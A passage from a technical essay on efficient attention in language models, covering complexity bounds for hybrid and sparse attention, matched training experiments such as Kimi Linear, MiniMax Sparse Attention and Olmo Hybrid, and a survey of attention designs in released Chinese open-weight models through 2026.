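Hybrids also have limits. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, studied a chain of lookups in which each result determines where to look next. The model must finish the chain before it writes anything. For a chain of length L, L + 1 full-attention layers are enough. A hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers can't solve the task, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each of them. This suggests that linear layers can't replace the missing full-attention layers here.

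However, its conditions are far from practice. Even for L = 2, the easiest case, the number of heads times the head size times the bits per number must be at most n^(1/1024) for a text of n tokens. With 64 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits, n would have to be a number with more than 5,000 digits. A model can also write down the intermediate results and do one lookup at a time.

Hybrids may face less severe bounds than attention alone. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) compares lower bounds for a chain of two lookups. The bound grows as n log n for a single attention layer, but only as √n when recurrent layers surround it. The recurrent layers may help, but a weaker lower bound doesn't prove that they do.

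### Why attention seems to need quadratic time

The second family of theorems limits computing time, and adding memory does not get around these limits. The proofs assume the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which is unproved and would imply that P ≠ NP. SETH concerns puzzles in which each of n variables is true or false and a list of conditions must all hold. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and under SETH no method is substantially faster for all such puzzles. More precisely, for any ε above zero there is a number k such that no method can solve every puzzle with at most k variables per condition in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

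If SETH is true, finding the closest pair among two sets of n vectors takes nearly n² steps. In 2023, Alman and Song showed that a fast method for approximating attention extremely accurately would also find such pairs quickly, so SETH rules out such a method. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) extended the result to rough approximations in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. They proved that when all values lie between 0 and 1, no method whose time grows as n^1.9, or any other power below 2, can guarantee an error below 0.5 on every input. A method that ignores the input and always returns 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5.

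The result holds when the head size grows at least as fast as log n and the entries of queries and keys grow at least as fast as the square root of log n. If either grows more slowly, near-linear methods with very small errors exist.

Haverbeck and colleagues also proved a limit on decoding. No method that takes n^0.9 steps per new token can guarantee to find a small set of keys that receives a substantial share of the attention, where such a set exists, even if a server first spends a long time organising the cache. The theorem applies to selection through a tree, which takes time proportional to log n, but not to a plain indexer, which scans every key. If SETH holds, a tree search must therefore miss the important tokens on some inputs.

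These theorems still allow large savings by a constant factor, like those of MiniMax's sparse attention.

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, found tasks that no subquadratic model can do, even one that doesn't imitate softmax attention. In one task, the model receives n short documents and has to find the two most similar ones, judged by the keywords they share. Under SETH, this takes nearly n² steps. A single attention head, with small feed-forward networks before and after it, can decide whether some pair of documents is more similar than a given threshold.

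A thousand documents form only about half a million pairs, which a chip can compare in well under a second. The theorem describes how the work grows, but does not give a length at which a fast model would start to fail.

### Where recurrent layers have the advantage

State tracking means following a situation through a series of steps that change it, where the order of the steps matters. One example is following the ball in the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and repeatedly swaps the cups. Keeping track of a program's variables as it repeatedly swaps their contents is the same problem.

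*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, explains why tracking swaps is hard for transformers. A transformer does a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, so it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Tracking swaps among five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track arbitrarily many swaps without writing down intermediate steps.

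Recurrence alone doesn't solve the problem. Mamba is recurrent but has the same limit, because its update only scales each entry of the state separately. The delta rule can mix entries, but it needs a change that Grazzi and colleagues published in 2025. Its removal step multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ. With β between 0 and 1, this can shrink the state's component along the key k but can't reverse it. The change lets β range from 0 to 2, which makes reversal possible because the matrix's eigenvalue in that direction can then reach −1.

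For k = (1, −1)/√2, the ordinary rule at full strength (β = 1) turns the state (5, 2) into (3.5, 3.5), which loses the difference between the two entries. Setting β = 2 swaps them exactly, giving (2, 5). A layer that can swap any two entries can follow the shell game through any number of swaps.

Merrill and colleagues then combined state tracking and recall in one task. The input is a long list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list, and a series of swaps among the pointers. The model has to return the bit the first pointer points to after the swaps. A transformer can't follow the swaps (assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ), and a recurrent model can't store the list. A hybrid can do both, whether its recurrent layers come before or after its attention layers.

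This gives developers a reason to build hybrids even if chips and memory are plentiful, but it probably does not explain the main Chinese hybrids. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all lack the change that allows negative eigenvalues, so they don't have the ability that the proof requires. If their developers had mainly wanted state tracking, they would have had good reason to make this small change.

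### From worst cases to ordinary text

The copying bound assumes random strings, but ordinary text is partly predictable. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a small full-attention model whose average loss on web text was about 3.4 bits per token, excluding the few tokens that called for recall. An ideal memory that used this model to compress the text would therefore need about a fifth of the 17 bits per token needed for random strings.

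Most predictions also don't require looking anything up. In a sample of educational web pages, split into stretches of 4,096 tokens, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text. A model could therefore be poor at recall and still predict ordinary text well on average. Agents' work is probably closer to the worst case, because agents often have to reproduce file names, identifiers and lines of code exactly.

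The theorems on computing time also concern the hardest inputs. Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that a fast approximation has to exploit some structure in the data. Trained models often provide such structure by concentrating their attention on few tokens, but whether they do so reliably enough for a fast approximation to work has to be measured.

A proof that a model can do something shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but that a model with such a state may never learn to store them.

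## Training experiments that change only the attention

To measure how a new kind of attention affects a model's abilities, developers train two models of the same size on the same data but with different attention. If nothing else differs, any difference in test scores should come from the attention or from chance. Most of these experiments also changed something else, such as the position encoding, and some of the gains come from that.

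### Kimi Linear against full attention

Moonshot trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had 48 billion parameters and used 3 billion of them per token. One model used MLA in every layer, another combined Gated DeltaNet with MLA, and the third, Kimi Linear, combined KDA with MLA. The long-text tests in the table, from RULER down, used texts of up to 128K tokens.

| Test | What it measures | Full MLA | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
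|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus | programming | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER | artificial search, tracing and counting tasks | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | finding one of several similar passages | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench v2 | questions about long documents | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
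| Frames | questions that combine several documents | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

*Kimi Linear* reports that its model beat full MLA on most tests, although the abstract claims a sizeable lead on every task. Before instruction training, Kimi Linear won 13 of 14 tests and tied on the other. After instruction training, it won 10 of 12, with its largest lead on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (62.1 against 57.1). It won five of eight long-text tests. Moonshot also trained both models further on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and Kimi Linear's accuracy rose faster.

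Only the KDA hybrid beat full MLA on both exam questions and long texts in this experiment. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid was slightly better than full MLA on exam questions but worse on long texts. Another developer also found that KDA outperformed Gated DeltaNet. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised MMLU-Pro by 5 points and mathematics scores by 2 to 6. That test did not include a full-attention model.

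### Position encoding and convolutions

Kimi Linear beat the full MLA baseline on long texts only when its MLA layers used no position encoding. The baseline presumably used RoPE throughout, as MLA models normally do. With RoPE in its MLA layers, Kimi Linear averaged 51.8 on the long-text tests and scored 78.8 on RULER, below full MLA on both, so replacing most of the attention layers did not help on long texts by itself.

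A full-attention model might gain from a similar change. Liu and colleagues trained full-attention models of up to 1 billion parameters with RoPE in only part of the attention. These models predicted text better than models with RoPE everywhere and also did better on long texts. Moonshot's comparison did not include a full-attention baseline with partial RoPE.

Another part of the gain may come from the short convolution in KDA layers, which ordinary attention layers lack. Moonshot tested its effect on smaller models using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. On text kept out of training, full attention reached a perplexity of 5.77, Kimi Linear 5.65, and Kimi Linear without the convolution 5.70. The convolution thus accounts for 0.05 of the 0.12 improvement.

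Allen-Zhu (*Physics of Language Models*, 2025) tested how much ordinary transformers gain from similar convolutions. These "Canon layers" add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it, at four points in every layer. They add less than 0.2% to the parameter count. In a transformer with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, Canon layers raised the MMLU score from 60.6 to 62.4. The model with Canon layers matched the other model's final score after about 30% fewer tokens. The 1.8-point gain is close to Kimi Linear's 2.2-point lead over full MLA on the same test. However, the model with Canon layers also applied RoPE to only a quarter of each head's numbers, so the gain can't be attributed to the convolutions alone.

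So a full-attention model with the same small additions might have matched Kimi Linear on many of these tests. That would still be a good result for the hybrid, because it needs about a quarter as much cache.

### How many full-attention layers a hybrid needs

Moonshot chose its 3:1 ratio with the same small models, which used 653 million parameters per token.

| KDA layers per MLA layer | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on other text |
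|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The differences between 1:1, 3:1 and 7:1 are small, and perplexity may be the wrong measure for choosing between them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that perplexity mostly reflects short-range prediction and can miss a loss of recall. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The models covered six kinds of recurrent layer and five mixing ratios, one of which had no full attention. A 1.3-billion-parameter transformer scored 42.3% on RULER, their measure of recall.

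| Linear layers per full layer | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | HGRN2 | GLA | Average recall (%) | Average on language tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No full layers | 32.0 | 35.6 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 25.6 | 47.2 |
| 24 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 33.8 | 47.6 |
| 12 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 34.0 | 47.8 |
| 6 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 33.0 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 33.2 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

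(GLA and HGRN2 both give each channel its own decay and have no delta rule. HGRN2 also ties the two operations together, so that a channel that forgets more also writes more. The language average covers all six kinds of layer and both model sizes.)

Average recall rises from 25.6% without full attention to 39.7% when one layer in four uses full attention, while scores on ordinary language tests barely change. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend Gated DeltaNet or HGRN2 with three to six linear layers per full-attention layer. They write in their summary that recall nearly doubles when the ratio of linear to full-attention layers falls from 24:1 to 3:1, but in their table recall rises by only about a sixth.

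The individual columns are noisy. DeltaNet did better at 24:1 than at 12:1 or 6:1, and HGRN2 did better at 6:1 than at 3:1. The experiment is good evidence that some full attention helps recall, but it can't show whether 3:1 is better than 6:1. None of the models worked with texts longer than 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio for a million tokens could be quite different.

When Wang and colleagues added full attention, the ranking of recurrent layers changed. Gated DeltaNet was the best layer on its own, but at 1.3 billion parameters the best HGRN2 hybrid and the best Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored the same on language tests. Both scored 56.5%, compared with 54.8% for the transformer. A developer therefore can't choose a layer for a hybrid from tests of purely recurrent models.

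### Sparse attention against GQA

MiniMax compared its sparse attention, MSA, with GQA in models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token. Training used a total of 3 trillion tokens of text, images and video. One model used GQA throughout, another used MSA from the start except during the indexer's warm-up, and a third switched from GQA to MSA late in training. Lai and colleagues report these scores, among others.

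| Test | GQA | MSA from the start | Converted to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.7 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 58.3 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
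| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 44.8 | 44.0 | 45.7 |
| MultiPL-E MBPP (programming) | 82.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 46.8 | 45.9 | 44.5 |
| VisualWebBench (web pages) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| EgoSchema (video) | 29.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 |

The model trained with MSA from the start beat the GQA model on 24 of the 30 tests with ordinary scores. It scored lower on BBH, ARC Challenge, TriviaQA, BigCodeBench, MultiPL-E and MMMU, by at most 1.1 points each. It was very slightly worse at predicting the text of three of four sets of agent tasks.

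The large gains, such as 12.8 points on VisualWebBench and 8 on EgoSchema, probably have other causes, since reading fewer tokens is unlikely to improve a model this often. The two models predicted their training text almost equally well throughout. The converted model has the same sparse attention as the other MSA model, yet it scored 9 points lower on VisualWebBench and nearly 12 points lower on EgoSchema. Differences in training, or chance, can evidently change these scores about as much as the attention does. The comparison supports the conclusion that MSA reduces quality little, if at all, up to 32K tokens, a length at which each query reads at most a sixteenth of the text, but it is weaker evidence that MSA improves quality.

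### Converting a trained model

For the converted model, MiniMax trained a GQA model on 2.6 trillion tokens, replaced its attention with MSA, and trained it on another 400 billion tokens. MiniMax used the first 40 billion of these to warm up the indexer with a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

The converted model performed about as well as the GQA model with the same total training, scoring better on 14 of the 30 tests, worse on 15 and equal on one. On most mathematics, image and video tests, it did worse than the model that used MSA from the start. Lai and colleagues suggest that a model trained with sparse attention throughout has more time to adapt to it.

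MiniMax then trained the converted model on about 140 billion tokens of long text and tested it at 128K tokens, where each query reads about a sixty-fourth of the input. The model scored 72.1 on RULER, compared with 72.0 with full attention. On HELMET, a broader set of long-text tasks, it scored 45.9, compared with 46.5 with full attention. Lai and colleagues still list closing a gap in long-text retrieval as future work. They did not report 128K scores for the model trained with MSA from the start.

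Conversion therefore used about 13% of the training tokens. A developer with little computing power can adopt sparse attention without training a new model, and loses less if the experiment fails. MSA makes conversion easy because it adds only two matrices to each GQA layer and leaves the rest in place. A recurrent layer needs a new update rule, with decays and write strengths that the original model never learned. Researchers have also tried to fine-tune existing models into hybrids with recurrent layers, but in the matched experiments on such hybrids described here, the developers trained every model from scratch.

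### Sliding windows against recurrent layers

Hybrids can also combine full attention with sliding windows, which are simpler than recurrent layers. The largest direct comparison of the two kinds of layer is between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3, the earlier model, has 7 billion parameters and uses a 4,096-token window in three of every four layers. Merrill and colleagues replaced those window layers with Gated DeltaNet, modified to allow negative eigenvalues, and trained the new model on 6 trillion tokens.

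At the end of this training, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU-Pro (35.7 against 31.2), mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and multiple-choice questions. It scored lower on programming (17.1 against 19.6) and open-ended questions (66.8 against 68.5). It matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens. Gated DeltaNet normally includes a short convolution, so some of this saving may come from the same source as the gains from Canon layers.

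Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on longer texts, then tested them on RULER. Olmo 3 used YaRN, a method that adjusts RoPE's rotation speeds for long texts. They tried two versions of Olmo Hybrid, one with YaRN and one with RoPE removed.

| Text length | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, no RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8K | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
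| 16K | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32K | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64K | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues highlight a gain of 14.1 points at 64K, but 8.1 of those come from removing RoPE. With YaRN in both models, the gain is 6 points. At 4K, Olmo 3 is ahead, probably because its window covers the entire text, so its window layers work like full attention. The recurrent layers do better once the text is longer than the window. They also need much less memory, about 1 MiB per layer against 16 MiB for a full window.

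These long-text scores come from a less strict comparison than the earlier ones. Between the main training run and the long texts, Olmo Hybrid went through an intermediate stage with somewhat different data and larger batches, and Merrill and colleagues merged the results of two runs. Any of these changes could have contributed to its lead.

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of hybrid in smaller models, of 376 million to 1 billion parameters, with a much shorter window of 128 tokens. They trained the models first on 50 billion tokens in texts of 4K tokens, then on 5 billion in texts of 32K. The window hybrids handled texts beyond 4K better after the first stage, but the hybrids with linear layers were ahead after the second. Wider windows reduced the window hybrids' disadvantage after the second stage but made them worse at texts longer than those they had trained on.

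Linear layers are therefore the better choice, at least at this scale, for a developer who has the budget to train on long texts. Attention windows suit a developer who trains mostly on short texts and needs the model to handle somewhat longer ones.

### Tuning, chance and missing twins

Moonshot tested its own design, KDA, and MiniMax tested its own, MSA. A developer whose new design fails has less reason to publish a detailed comparison, so the published results probably look better than all the results, including unpublished ones, would. The Olmo comparison and the study by Wang and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they tested layers that other groups had designed.

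A new design can also score higher than the baseline because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Allen-Zhu first searched for good learning rates, then trained every model at the two or three best. The resulting 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher on a set of ten tests than one of the same size that Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. That gap is as large as many of the differences between designs in this field.

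In a series of smaller experiments, Moonshot tuned the settings of five full-attention models and gave Kimi Linear the same settings without further tuning. Kimi Linear still reached a given loss with less computation. Poor tuning of the full-attention models is therefore unlikely to explain its advantage, though the differences in position encoding and convolutions still could.

Chance can also affect these comparisons, because training runs at this scale are too expensive to repeat many times. In Allen-Zhu's runs, a single model's MMLU score moved by two to three points from one checkpoint to the next, so a two-point lead on one test could depend on when the developer stopped training. Kimi Linear's 13 wins and one tie are harder to explain this way, but they all come from the same pair of models, so they are not independent results.

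Small experiments can also miss real differences between designs. Allen-Zhu found that most differences between carefully tuned designs disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, then became measurable at 1 trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues trained their larger models at the same size and on the same 100 billion tokens, which might be why their language scores barely changed with the ratio.

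Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens roughly measures each comparison's scale. Olmo's is the largest, at 7 billion parameters times 6 trillion tokens. MiniMax's is a little under half the size of Olmo's, and Kimi Linear's is a tenth the size of Olmo's. Moonshot trained the released version of Kimi Linear on 5.7 trillion tokens, four times as many as in the comparison, and published no full-attention version of that model.

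The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have no counterpart trained the same way but with full attention. Such a counterpart would cost at least as much to train as the model itself, and nobody would use it afterwards. Everyone, including the developers who chose these designs, therefore has to extrapolate from smaller models to judge whether the results hold at the largest scale.

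### What the cheaper layers learn

Allen-Zhu's main experiment compared transformers with models made entirely of linear or other recurrent layers. These were Mamba-2 and improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet. The experiment used models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all the linear models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Averaged over 13 standard tests, an 8-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model scored 68.0 and the plain transformer 66.9. With Canon layers, they scored 68.2 and 67.7.

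A simple recall test gave a very different result. Each prompt contained five sentences that each stated a person's birth year, separated by unrelated text from Wikipedia, and the model had to output the first person's birth year. Picking one of the five years at random would be correct 20% of the time. The table shows the results for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
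|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | over 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% (with Canon layers) | at most 50.2% |

The models had enough memory for the task. In the 8-billion-parameter models, each layer's recurrent state holds about a million numbers, far more than five names and years need. Allen-Zhu concludes that linear models are slow to learn this skill. The question comes last, so they have to learn to keep such facts before it is clear which one they will need. Larger models did better. The worst score at 500 tokens rose from 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters to 94.9% at 8 billion, so much longer training might close the gap.

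The delta rule, which is meant to improve recall, gave no consistent advantage here. With Canon layers and 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the Gated DeltaNet model scored 54.9% and the GLA model 71.4% at 3 billion parameters. At 8 billion, they scored 68.2% and 66.6%. Moonshot had found a clearer benefit in two-layer models trained only on artificial tasks such as recall, where KDA did best and Mamba-2, which has no delta rule, failed. A better update rule may increase what a layer can learn without much changing what it does learn from web text.

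Many common tests miss this weakness. In one popular test, the model has to find an artificial sentence, such as one announcing a "special magic number", in a long text. Every model that Allen-Zhu trained, linear or not, scored at least 99.4% on this at 500 tokens. Even a recurrent layer retains the artificial sentence because it stands out, while an ordinary fact is harder to distinguish from the surrounding text.

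The hybrid and sparse models also retain some full attention or a complete cache, so their recall should be much better. Still, they show a similar pattern, tending to gain on artificial search tasks and lose a little on questions about documents.

| Model | Artificial search task, full attention → new design | Questions about documents, full attention → new design |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | MRCR: 22.6 → 29.6 | LongBench v2: 36.1 → 35.0; Frames: 60.5 → 58.8 |
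| MiniMax's converted model, 128K tokens | RULER, several hidden items: 96.6 → 98.9 | RULER questions: 47.8 → 46.8; HELMET retrieval and ranking: 34.6 → 32.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters | RULER, one hidden item: 55.9 → 87.5 | RULER questions: 41.2 → 30.0 |

Most of the losses are only one or two points, and each could be due to chance. But the differences all go in the same direction, in experiments by three separate groups. These models are therefore probably worse at handling real documents than you would expect from their RULER scores.

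The full-attention layers in a hybrid seem to do most of the long-range retrieval. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hybrids that use sliding windows with hybrids that use recurrent layers. The type of cheaper layer mainly affected how quickly a hybrid became good at long texts. The hybrids differed substantially after little training but converged to a similar level with more. The gap that Liu and colleagues found after 55 billion tokens might therefore shrink with more training.

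A result from Wang and colleagues also suggests that the linear-attention layers affect what the full-attention layers learn. Their hybrids with RetNet, which uses a fixed decay, had almost no recall, even with full attention in one layer out of four. Those full-attention layers had a complete cache and could in principle have retrieved the answer from it, so the models must have failed to learn how.

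*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* recommends spending less effort on making the efficient-attention layers more capable and more on helping full attention learn to retrieve. HySparse, another design from 2026, relies directly on its full-attention layers for retrieval. Its sparse layers reuse the tokens that an earlier full-attention layer selected, along with that layer's cache, according to *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report*.

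If the layers that replace full attention do mainly affect how fast a model learns, a developer with enough training compute can choose whichever type runs best on its chips and lose little quality. Hardware could then determine the choice between windowed attention, recurrent layers and sparse selection, even if it played no part in the decision to move away from full attention.

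## The record of released models

Nobody trains a second version of a frontier model with full attention just to compare the two, so released models are the best evidence of which attention designs developers trust at full scale. They also allow comparisons between countries.

### A count of releases

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, keeps the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a public collection of cards that describe the architectures of notable open-weight models. In early September 2026, the gallery had 101 cards. Of the models they described, 27 had sliding windows or a similar local pattern in some layers, 15 had linear attention, 7 had Mamba-2 or a related recurrent layer, and 6 used DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). A model with two kinds of layer can appear in two of these groups.

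By October 17, the gallery had grown by ten cards to 111. Counting the additions the same way gives 33 models with windowed attention, 16 with linear attention, 8 with Mamba-type layers and 7 with DSA. The largest group, with 42 models, still uses full attention in every layer, usually with GQA or MLA, but most of those models are older.

| Release date | Models in the gallery | Full attention in every layer | Share |
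|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| January–June 2025 | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| July–December 2025 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| January–June 2026 | 45 | 14 | 31% |
| July–mid-October 2026 | 27 | 2 | 7% |

The real decline is probably less steep. Raschka chose the models himself, unusual designs are more likely to be noticed, and he included several of the older models only for comparison. The gallery also leaves out some early hybrids, such as MiniMax-01 and the hybrid versions of IBM's Granite 4.0. Still, the only two models in the gallery since July 2026 that use full attention throughout are small, with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.

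### Four Chinese developers

MiniMax, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot and DeepSeek each took a different approach. The last column of the table gives Raschka's figures for how much the cache grows per token when stored in 16-bit numbers. Most of these figures leave out the indexer's keys.

| Model | Released | Attention layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Lightning Attention and full | – |
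| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | 62 full | 248 KiB |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 57 sparse, 3 full | 120 KiB |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | 68 sparse | – |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 94 full | 188 KiB |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 36 linear, 12 full | 24 KiB |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 45 linear, 15 full | 30 KiB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 36 linear, 12 sparse | 24 KiB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 61 full | 68.6 KiB |
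| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 20 linear, 7 full | 7.9 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 linear, 24 full | 27 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 linear, 24 sparse | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 61 full | 68.6 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 61 sparse | 68.6 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 61 compressed | 7.7 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 38 compressed and sparse, 2 window | 3.1 KiB |

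### Why MiniMax gave up linear attention

MiniMax adopted linear attention before the other three. Its first two hybrids, MiniMax-01 and M1, used Lightning Attention, but the company returned to full attention with M2 and kept it in M2.5 (February 2026) and M2.7 (March 2026).

MiniMax explained the decision in a post after M2's release. During the development of MiniMax-01, the hybrid did as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, such as MMLU and LongBench, and so did smaller hybrids. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which the model needs the result of one step to find the next. MiniMax devised substitute tests for this weakness and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But the company didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid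 had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Finding out would have taken a lot of computation, because harder tasks require more of it to tell a real difference from chance.

MiniMax also encountered serious numerical precision errors during M1's reinforcement learning, and found that linear attention was far more sensitive to low precision than full attention. This is plausible because a recurrent layer computes each state from the previous one, so errors can carry forward.

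MiniMax also tried adding sliding windows to a model trained with full attention and then continuing its training. It tested windows in whole layers and in some of the heads within a layer. Both versions got noticeably worse as texts got longer. MiniMax's explanation is that early training determines which heads fetch information from far back, and later training hardly changes this. A window cuts those heads off from distant tokens, while sparse selection keeps every earlier token available. That may be why Lai and colleagues could later convert a trained model to MiniMax Sparse Attention with little loss.

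The post gives no scores for the multi-hop weakness, so outsiders can't judge how large it was. The claim is still credible because MiniMax was criticising its own earlier design. It also shows a limit of the matched experiments on smaller models, which could have missed the same weakness.

However, the problem may lie in Lightning Attention rather than in linear attention generally. Lightning Attention has a fixed decay, as does RetNet, and RetNet hybrids had almost no recall in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Ant Group's later choices fit this explanation, because the company dropped the fixed decay in its Ling models but kept linear attention. Ling 2.5 and 2.6, with a trillion parameters each, had 70 Lightning layers and 10 MLA layers. Ling 3.0 Flash, from August 2026, has 35 KDA layers and 7 MLA layers.

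Chip scarcity does not easily explain MiniMax's return to full attention. In October 2025, the Chinese company chose the design that needs more computation and memory on long texts, although it already had a working alternative. The loss of quality with that alternative is a better explanation.

M3 ended the full-attention period after eight months. Its cache grows half as fast as M2's because M3 stores half as many numbers per token in each layer, not because of selection. M4 goes further, with sparse attention in all 68 of its attention layers, according to the software directory TrustList. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active per token. The company launched M4 on December 3, 2026, and has promised to release the weights after safety evaluations, so outsiders can't check the layers yet.

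### How Qwen introduced linear attention

Alibaba tried linear attention in a side model before it changed the main series. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, mixed Gated DeltaNet with full attention while the rest of the Qwen3 family still used only full attention. Five months later, Qwen3.5 brought the same mix to the flagship. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba kept this design through Qwen3.8. The largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters and 92 layers, according to the cloud provider Vultr.

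Every Qwen hybrid in the gallery has three linear layers for each attention layer, whether it has 27 billion parameters or 397 billion. Alibaba evidently found no reason to change the ratio as the models grew. MiniMax, by contrast, had reported that its own hybrid's weakness appeared at larger sizes.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Qwen4, replaced the remaining full-attention layers with Qwen Sparse Attention. Qwen4-35B-A3B is the first Qwen4 model that anyone can inspect. It combines linear and sparse attention and accepts more than a million tokens (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*). Alibaba had launched the flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16 but kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). If other developers do the same, the public record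 will increasingly cover only their smaller models.

### Moonshot's delay

Moonshot published Kimi Linear in October 2025 with a comparison in which it beat full attention on most tests. Moonshot's next three large models, Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, still kept K2's 61 MLA layers. The company did not use linear attention in its flagship until K3, nine months after Kimi Linear.

The delay probably arose because the three K2 successors reuse K2's trillion-parameter backbone with further training, and recurrent layers are hard to add to a model already trained without them. Moonshot therefore had to wait until it trained a new model from scratch. A release can come many months after the decision behind it, which makes it harder to match releases with changes in chip supply.

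Developers can add sparse selection faster. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3. It was out by November 16, 2026, when Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) compared Alibaba's new model with it. Raschka (2026) notes in *Blog and Notes* that only K3's 24 MLA layers changed, by gaining DSA. The matching layer counts suggest that Moonshot converted K3 rather than starting again.

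### DeepSeek and the developers that followed it

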